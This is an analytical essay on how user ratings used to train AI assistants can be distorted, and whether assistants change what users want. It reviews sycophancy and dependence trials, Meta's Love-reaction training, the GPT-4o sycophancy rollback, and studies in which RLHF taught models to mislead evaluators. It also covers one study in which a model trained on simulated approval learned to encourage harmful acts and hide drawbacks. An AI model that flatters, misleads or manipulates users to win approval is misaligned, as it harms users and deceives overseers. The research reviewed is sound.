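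*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm for adjusting ratings already known to be biased, not for finding them. Zhang and colleagues (2017), whose work Adomavicius and colleagues review, tried to do without that knowledge. They assumed that people conform to earlier ratings when these are close to an item's actual quality and react against them when they are far off. Modelling this behaviour made predictions of ratings somewhat more accurate. But a model can predict biased ratings more accurately without getting any closer to the ratings people would have given if they had not seen earlier ones, and nobody appears to have tested the assumed behaviour in an experiment.

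A more established method, inverse propensity scoring, corrects a different fault, the overrepresentation of items the system shows more often. If a feed is ten times as likely to show a man comedies as documentaries, the method gives each of his documentary ratings ten times the weight of a comedy rating. This compensates for the shortage of documentary ratings, but it does not correct one that is half a star too high, and the extra weight can magnify that error.

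Preventing the bias has worked better than correcting it. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. None removed the bias, but graphical displays reduced it more than numerical ones. This seems to be partly because people can easily carry over a predicted number of stars when their own rating is also in stars. In a later experiment, lists of recommended items without predicted ratings produced no discernible bias. A site that wants honest ratings can therefore recommend films without showing predicted ratings.

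An assistant's developer can't prevent influence on raters by hiding predicted ratings. ChatGPT doesn't display any, but each answer is itself an attempt to persuade or reassure the person who will judge it, and that person has to see the answer to rate it.

### What raters believe and what the question asks

Developers can in principle control what paid raters see and know. Two sets of experiments show how much what raters see and know matters, though neither used a chatbot's answers.

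Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to help improve a self-driving car by choosing between paired videos of simulated driving. Both cars in each pair drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Some participants had first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely. Others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group had watched neither video.

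After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe drive ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the probability that the person who saw the crash is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person is. Neither group differed detectably from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show which video moved people away from their usual answers. The analysis used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

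Not all of this is bias, because a sensible rater should take the system's ability into account. Driving close to an obstacle, for example, is a good idea only for a skilled driver. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated raters and a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When the agent made half its moves at random, training on feedback from raters who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who assumed it never moved at random. They recommend showing raters representative examples of what the system does. A developer could misuse this procedure by showing only the successes.

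In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed people's stated preferences without changing their goals. Participants learned a delivery game in which they lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of partly completed routes. A person can judge such a route by the points earned so far, or by how many points it gives up compared with the best possible play. The two methods can favour different routes, since a van may collect several coins while driving away from its destination.

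When the screen displayed one of these two measures, people's choices fitted that measure better than a control group's did, although nobody had told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate a measure had a similar effect. When they moved on to a different game, the lesson about points collected still influenced them, but the harder lesson about points given up did not, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question also shifted preferences in some of the tests.

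Every participant in these experiments had learned the same scoring rule, so the differences came from how they applied it. Ratings that agreed more closely with a measure weren't always more useful. Systems did comparatively badly when they learned from raters trained to count the points scored so far, even though those raters had followed their instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters changed their answers because they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

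A developer can write better questions and show raters representative examples. It has much less control over the influence of the answers themselves.

### Approval of misleading and flattering answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers was correct. Some answers came from the model before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and others from the same model afterwards. The training made answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. Evaluators accepted wrong answers from the trained model more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems.

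Those models are now old, and an evaluator with an afternoon to run a program would have caught more of its mistakes than the time limit allowed. But people who press thumbs-up in a chat window usually spend less than three minutes deciding, and much of the advice they ask for has no reference answer to check it against.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports two experiments on personal advice with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Talking to a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its responses higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

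People's higher ratings of the sycophantic model weren't necessarily wrong. A person who has been treated badly may be right not to apologize and to value an adviser who supports them. But the model supported people whether or not they deserved it, so they can't have rated it higher because it judged their conflicts better.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looks for a similar pattern in ordinary use. The researchers ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to detect what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads someone to believe false things about the world, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote a whole message to a partner or relative, which the user then seemed to send word for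 word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were much more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

Users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Some conversations contained signs that this had already happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. Approval of these conversations was below the usual rate when value judgments or actions had been distorted. It stayed high when users had come to believe something false, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

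This evidence is weaker than an experiment. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. People who ask an assistant to settle a family quarrel may also rate more generously than people who ask it to fix a spreadsheet, whatever the assistant replies. Still, the fall in approval after regret is hard to explain by generosity alone, and it suggests that some people would have rated differently if they had waited.

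### Three faults in a rating

A rating can mislead a developer in three ways. Something may have distorted it when the person gave it, the person may have given it before the consequences were known, or it may accurately reflect a preference that the system has changed. The woman who asked an assistant whether to leave her job and open a bakery could press thumbs-up in any of these cases, and the log would look the same.

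Suppose an app shows a notice beside an assistant's reply saying that 92% of users found it helpful, and a user gives the reply a thumbs-up that she would not have given without the notice. The notice has biased her rating. The developer can hide the notice from a random group of users, compare how often the two groups approve, and subtract the average difference. Because people vary, this correction may be wrong for her in particular, but it has a clear target, the rating she would have given without the notice.

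Now suppose that there is no notice and she sincerely finds the reply helpful, but the bakery closes after eight months because the assistant never mentioned that most of her savings would go on rent. Her thumbs-up accurately reported what she thought that day, and no adjustment to that day's ratings will reveal the omission. The developer has to collect new data, for example by asking a sample of users months later how the advice turned out or by having an expert check it. With enough of these later answers, the developer could train a statistical model to predict which kinds of early approval tend to turn into regret. Later ratings can also mislead, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and the people who answer a survey about a failed business may not be typical. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in a similar position when they approved programs that would later fail, but a developer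 can run a program immediately instead of waiting eight months.

In the remaining case, a year of warm replies has made her prefer encouragement to frank advice. She knows how the bakery turned out, and nothing on the screen influences her choice, but she still chooses an encouraging reply over a frank one. Her rating exactly matches her current preference. In the equation for displayed predictions, $r$ equals $q$ because $q$ itself has changed. A perfect method for removing bias would estimate the bias as zero and leave the rating unchanged.

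A developer could measure this change too, by giving some users a blunt assistant for the year and others a warm one. The difference in their later ratings would show how far the warm one had moved people, and the developer could subtract it. The arithmetic is the same as for the notice about the 92%, but a user who had the warm assistant would have no reason to accept the result as a correction. She could agree that the notice had swayed her and that her real opinion was lower, but if someone told her about the year of warm replies, she could answer that she likes encouragement now and that this is her real opinion. Subtracting the change gives the preference she would have had with the blunt assistant more weight than the one she has. That may be the right choice, and Carroll and colleagues' penalty similarly gives weight to a user's earlier tastes, but the ratings can't justify it.

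Researchers can tell the three cases apart by removing the other explanations one at a time. They would ask for a second rating with any notice removed, then tell the person how the advice turned out and ask again. If the person still preferred flattering answers after both steps, and people who had used a blunter assistant did not, that would be some evidence that the person's preference had changed. Cheng and colleagues' results can't settle this, because people who already enjoyed agreement would have given the same high ratings. It would help to ask the same participants again after they had heard the other person's side of the quarrel.

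## Whether assistants change what their users want

The woman who comes to prefer encouragement after a year of warm replies is an invented example, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether assistants change what real people want. In an early test, described in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 question people for five minutes about what they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Krueger and colleagues' work had made them wonder whether the questioning itself would shift people's preferences. They compared these people's later judgments with those of people who had written down their preferences without talking to the model, and found no such shift. But each method had only 20 to 30 people per topic, so they could easily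 have missed a modest one. GPT-4 also only asked questions, and gave no advice or sympathy.

Later experiments mostly test whether talking to an AI makes people more inclined to turn to one again and less inclined to turn to other people.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with the same design, one using OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what they expected from telling an AI or a human stranger about it, and said which they would prefer. About two-thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to an AI or to another participant, regardless of their preference, and told them which. Human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

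After five minutes of text chat, 70.1% of the people who had talked with an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a human. The difference appeared whether people had first wanted an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that the partner people happen to get affects the one they choose later.

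The human listeners seem to have changed people's preferences more than the AI did. The paper's sample counts imply that 67.7% of the AI group had wanted an AI beforehand, so that group's share changed by only two or three points. In the human group, the share wanting an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. This comparison is rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", and there was no group that talked to nobody.

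The figures don't imply a steady drift toward AI either. If people always had their next conversation with the kind of partner they had just said they wanted, and the two percentages held for every conversation, the 24.6-point gap after the first conversation would shrink to about 6 points after the second and 1.5 after the third. The share choosing AI would settle at about 60%, slightly below where it started. Preferences would move further only if the effect of AI conversations built up, or if people kept talking to an AI because no human was available. Shi and colleagues emphasize availability, since an AI answers at any hour and people who want a human may settle for it.

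Much of the effect looks like learning. After talking to the AI, participants rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected, and found it less judgmental than expected. People who had first wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as people who had first wanted an AI had rated it beforehand. Participants also found human strangers less judgmental than expected, by 1.23 points, but those who had wanted a human got less emotional support from one than they had hoped for.

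The support and judgment people expected from a listener were the strongest predictors of whom they chose at the start. Someone who expects a chatbot to be cold and finds that it isn't can switch to it without changing what they want from a listener.

### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial that they ran with OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) covers the trial's other outcomes, including loneliness, time with other people and emotional dependence on AI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use personal prompts, non-personal prompts or topics of their own choosing. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues", and they could pick both a chatbot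 and a human.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The personal group's odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times those of the non-personal group. The open-ended group's shift away from humans did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

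Shi and colleagues summarize this as a shift that occurred only when conversations turned personal. They assigned the personal and non-personal topics at random, which makes the comparison much stronger than one between people who happened to talk about different things. But the open-ended group doesn't fit the summary very well. Only 9.6% of its conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. Perhaps a few such conversations are enough to cause the shift, or perhaps people who choose their own topics discover uses for a chatbot that the researchers' non-personal prompts never led to.

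The analysis of what people and the AI wrote is correlational. Automated classifiers measured 13 behaviours, 12 of which predicted a later preference for AI. The odds of choosing AI roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in how often the AI validated the user's feelings, and rose almost as much with how often users shared their problems. People who are growing to like a chatbot probably tell it more, which gives it more feelings to validate, so this result can't show that less validation would have produced a smaller shift.

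Dropout is another concern. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and 31.6% of those left in the personal group would have chosen AI before the trial had any effect, against 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. People who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have left the group that had to do it. Adjusting for initial preferences helps, but the preferences of those who stayed may also have been easier to shift toward AI.

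The trial can't show whether what people wanted changed or they just learned what a chatbot does well. Nearly half of the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but many may never have tried a chatbot on a personal matter. Finding out that it handles personal matters well would produce the same pattern. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there is no comparison with people who used no AI.

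### Advice that always agrees

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies, meaning that the hypotheses and planned analyses were recorded in advance. In the first, people wanted understanding and validation more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from either. In the second, people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for understanding and validation, but not for information.

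The third study, with 592 people, tested whether a single conversation affects what people expect from a friend, partner or relative. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 standard deviations).

The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Three groups had 12 conversations each with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They remained more inclined to ask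 friends and family, but the difference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one.

This is weaker evidence of a changed preference than it sounds. The weekly question was about the particular chatbot each person had, and people can like one chatbot more than another without their preferences changing. The difference also appeared early and persisted, which suggests a quick judgment of the product more than a taste that grew with use. The survey given before the first conversation was about AI chatbots in general, so it doesn't provide a comparable baseline, and the group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly questions.

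Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about as much time with others. Liking for the chatbot can't explain this difference so easily, because participants were rating their interactions with other people. Someone who finds the same friends less satisfying may have acquired a higher standard for feeling understood, which would be closer to a change in preference.

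Ibrahim and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. The lower satisfaction was associated with how closely the chatbot matched other people in making participants feel understood, not with how understanding the chatbot seemed on its own. They also tested whether flattery had simply turned participants against their friends, and found in a separate experiment with 1,099 people that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. However, satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered it or the neutral one may have raised it.

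Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no such effect overall in a smaller trial. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to a measure of social health that included how people felt about the things they did with others. With so few participants, though, the trial could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found.

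In Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Because participants had only three exchanges with each chatbot, their choice must mostly reflect a taste they already had, as in the demand-side explanation for recommenders. Ibrahim and colleagues did not offer the same choice to people who had just spent three weeks with one of the chatbots. Doing so would have shown whether use strengthens the taste.

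### Liking it less and wanting it more

If people only learn that a chatbot is better company than they thought, their enjoyment of it should rise along with their desire for more. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking" from "wanting", because people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in a trial that enrolled 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

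Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to its internal activity while it writes. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed lived experience and showed interest in the user. The cold versions were formal and distant.

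In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet those who had a warm version were sadder at the end of each week's conversations, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew. At the end of the month, they also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, adjusted for their answers at the start. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised that intention by 7.5 points.

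Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their liking fell while their wanting rose. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version of the assistant instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional topics instead of politics.

The combination of falling enjoyment and rising attachment is the hardest of these results to explain as a corrected belief. But the study measured wanting by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and agreement rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People can likewise be sad to leave a job they have stopped enjoying. The study also classified participants by the direction of their trends, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough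 to count as this combination.

Part of the difference in intentions could come from the cold versions putting people off. But after a month with a warm version, participants were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are actually conscious, and someone who believes that may see more reason to seek an AI's company.

Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but the coldest got many too, so the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall.

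### When the conversations stop

The month-long trials by Shi and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, and the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, took their last measurements as regular use ended, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. Kirk and colleagues did test a separate group of 1,506 people a month after a single session, with no contact with the AI in between. Whether they had talked to a warm or a cold version made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship by then. The researchers hadn't asked about that interest right after the session, so it's unclear whether an early effect faded or never existed. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that the preferences Shi and colleagues recorded after five minutes would last.

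Outside experiments, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows people who had found a companion chatbot on their own. Among 439 users of Character.AI, those who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be using it later, and later used it more for companionship. Habit formation would produce this pattern, but so would the people who liked it most at the start continuing to use it.

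A more direct test is to take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or a single day. Over the two weeks, the people blocked throughout became less lonely than those blocked for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI.

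So these people were still willing to turn to others after months of using ChatGPT. The result is more consistent with assistants replacing human contact because they are convenient than with assistants making people lose their desire for it. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and all had agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, an offer the most attached users would probably refuse.

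Two weeks after the block ended, people who had gone without AI for longer reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the others. But the ChatGPT records some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The records covered fewer people and only one product, so they don't prove the reports wrong. The mismatch is still a reason for caution about Shi and colleagues' trial, which measured preferences only by asking people whom they would choose.

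### How the effects compare with those of recommenders

The recommender experiments measured what people watched or what they thought about public affairs, while the assistant experiments mostly measured how much people wanted the assistant itself, compared with a stranger or a friend. Evidence of one kind of effect is not evidence of the other. None of these trials measured whether a month or more of encouraging answers makes people prefer encouraging answers to frank ones.

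The effects can't be ranked by size because they measure different things. X's algorithm moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, while a sycophantic chatbot narrowed the lead of friends and family over the chatbot in users' willingness to confide by 0.19 standard deviations. The comparison groups also differed, since one used a chronological feed and the other a neutral chatbot.

The longest assistant trials lasted about four weeks, compared with seven weeks for the X experiment and six months for the MovieLens experiment. In the X experiment, seven weeks without the algorithm did not move opinions back, perhaps because people kept following the same accounts.

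An assistant that remembers its users could preserve its influence in a similar way, but so far there is little sign that its influence depends on memory. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the model a memory made little difference to most outcomes. Any effects that built up over those weeks must therefore have been mostly due to changes in the users.

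## What assistants learn when trained on their users' ratings

An assistant can learn from preferences it has changed only if its developer trains it on its users' reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to do this, and Meta has published an experiment in which it did. It is much harder to find out how much users' reactions influence the training of today's assistants.

### Who supplies the ratings

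OpenAI may train its models on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

Anthropic's terms are similar. According to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic uses chats to improve its models if the user allows it, and may also train on any conversation the user has rated. It first separates the rating from the user's identity, and it doesn't combine the rating with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but it would also make it hard to tell from these records whether someone's ratings had changed over a year of use.

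A developer can use logged conversations in several ways. It can have someone other than the user judge answers to the user's questions. It can also keep rated conversations as a test, as OpenAI seems to have done with ones that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in these conversations than an earlier model. Or the developer can reward the model for answers that users like, which creates a much more direct feedback loop between users and the model. The two companies' policies permit all these uses but don't specify how much each matters.

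OpenAI also pays people to judge answers. *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese article in Báo Gia Lai, summarizes internal documents about this work that the news site 404 Media obtained. Hundreds of raters read real users' requests, work out what each user wanted, and score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. They have instructions to watch for excessive flattery and for answers in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person with feelings and experiences. Google has said that people may review some saved conversations with its assistant, Gemini, and Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

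Encouragement appeals less to such a rater than to the woman with the bakery plan, because the plan isn't the rater's own. Under the guidelines, the rater must also mark encouragement down if it turns into flattery. A user's influence is then mostly limited to which questions the model is trained on.

Users seem to have had much more influence on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from 2024. A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes how ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and how OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People involved told the newspaper that staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and the report credits it with much of GPT-4o's popularity. Early versions with a lot of this training did little better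 on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on users' choices for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

### Whether other training dilutes users' influence

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that it matters much, because developers reward several things besides users' approval. OpenAI rewards answers for correctness, safety and following its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Another language model can judge whether an answer follows written principles. A program can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and its results stay the same even if warm replies change what users prefer.

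How much protection this gives depends on the question. Suppose a developer scores each answer as 0.7 times its helpfulness, as paid raters would judge it, plus $w$ times its likely approval from users. On a mathematics problem, the right answer gets a helpfulness score of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Even if users' approval were 0.3 higher for the wrong answer, the right one would score higher overall for any $w$ below 2.3.

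On the bakery question, paid raters might give a frank answer 0.80 and an encouraging one 0.75, while users' approval is 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.7 for the encouraging one. The encouraging answer then wins whenever

$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.7w > 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.4w,$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 0.12. So even a small weight on users' approval can decide the answer when the other judges see little difference between the options. That is likely to be common in personal advice, where there is often no agreed right answer.

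Some evidence suggests that developers can limit flattery when they try. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. It also mentions one outside study that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and another, by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These improvements support the sceptic, but OpenAI could have achieved them by giving users' ratings less weight or by adding stronger signals against flattery. If it did the latter, users' ratings still push the model towards flattery.

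### What Love reactions taught Meta's assistant

The table compares the three versions that Han and colleagues tested in Meta's experiment. The versions differ only in the weight on users' approval. The helpfulness score comes from the reward model that Meta trained on paid annotators' judgments.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
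| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version, with a weight of 0.3, lost 16% of its helpfulness score. Both versions that rewarded Love also broke safety rules slightly more often. Users rarely love a refusal, so the model that predicted Love reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. The researchers tried removing such examples from its training data, but this made little difference, and they relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

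However, each of the three scores was used with its own set of prompts. The safety score applied to answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, while the Love score applied to answers to questions from ordinary users. So on those ordinary questions, nothing directly penalized an answer that users would love but a paid annotator would consider unhelpful. The other training could help only indirectly, through what the model learned from other prompts.

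The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model that predicted Love reactions was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on its predictions could make the assistant sound friendlier but do little to make it more accurate.

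The assistant also learned to say goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version started ending conversations for no reason, sometimes with phrases like "sending love". When the user typed gibberish, it sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. Both versions that rewarded Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

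This confuses cause and effect, because satisfied users were leaving anyway and happened to put the heart on the farewell. Even if every extra farewell had earned hearts at the rate in the training data, the farewells would account for only two or three percentage points of the 28% increase. Most of the increase must therefore have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The farewells also don't suggest a plan to keep people talking, since Han and colleagues worry that farewells might reduce engagement with the product in the long run.

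Because so few messages get a heart, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person can send many. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain.

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predicted Love score had a correlation of 0.95 with the live reaction rate. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that the score alone mainly captures a positive tone.

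### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

Despite such additional checks, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI blamed the thumbs ratings only in part. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so their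 share of the effect is unknown.

The sceptic can point out that the main signal had limited sycophancy until then. But several changes that each seemed harmless were together enough to make the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI noticed only after the release.

OpenAI noticed the problem so late partly because its tests before the release relied on the same kind of approval as the training. It gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers, and how much they used it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, they will also do so in a test, so counting thumbs can't catch the problem. The automated test results mostly looked good as well, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because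 users had reacted positively.

A New York Times investigation, as The Decoder summarizes it, differs from OpenAI's account in two ways. It reports that this version, which staff called "HH", won the user tests because people came back more often. The number of daily and weekly returning users had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, whereas OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

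If the newspaper is right, OpenAI selected a version of the model by a long-term measure, regardless of what it had rewarded in training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues had warned about this in 2023. But higher return rates don't show that HH changed anyone's tastes, because people who already liked agreement would also have come back more.

The investigation found that the version OpenAI restored was also somewhat sycophantic. This fits the Wall Street Journal's report that the company had trained GPT-4o on users' choices all along. Withdrawing the April update removed one use of users' feedback but probably left much of that feedback's earlier influence in place.

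OpenAI then promised to test new models for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when users like it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could mean two things. OpenAI could ask people weeks later how the model's advice turned out, and might then learn that the model had left out the bakery's rent. Or it could reward the model for keeping people satisfied over many months, which would create the long-horizon incentive that worries Russell.

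Some users became very attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company quickly restored access for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. In October, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a warmer tone because people missed the old one. Users can therefore shape an assistant by complaining as well as by rating its answers.

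Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. One of them wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Months with the model may have given these users a taste for that kind of company, or those who already wanted it may have been the ones who stayed. The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o, because by then users had to pay for a subscription and deliberately select the model.

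### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when it trains only on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their test conversations. The model talked with simulated users, and another language model produced the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, had the updated model hold new conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

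The experiments used four situations in which users might approve of bad answers. In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the political conversations, they liked the assistant to share their views. The assistant learned to encourage violence and theft, and to agree with political opinions, however extreme.

In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers arranged for those who tried it to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

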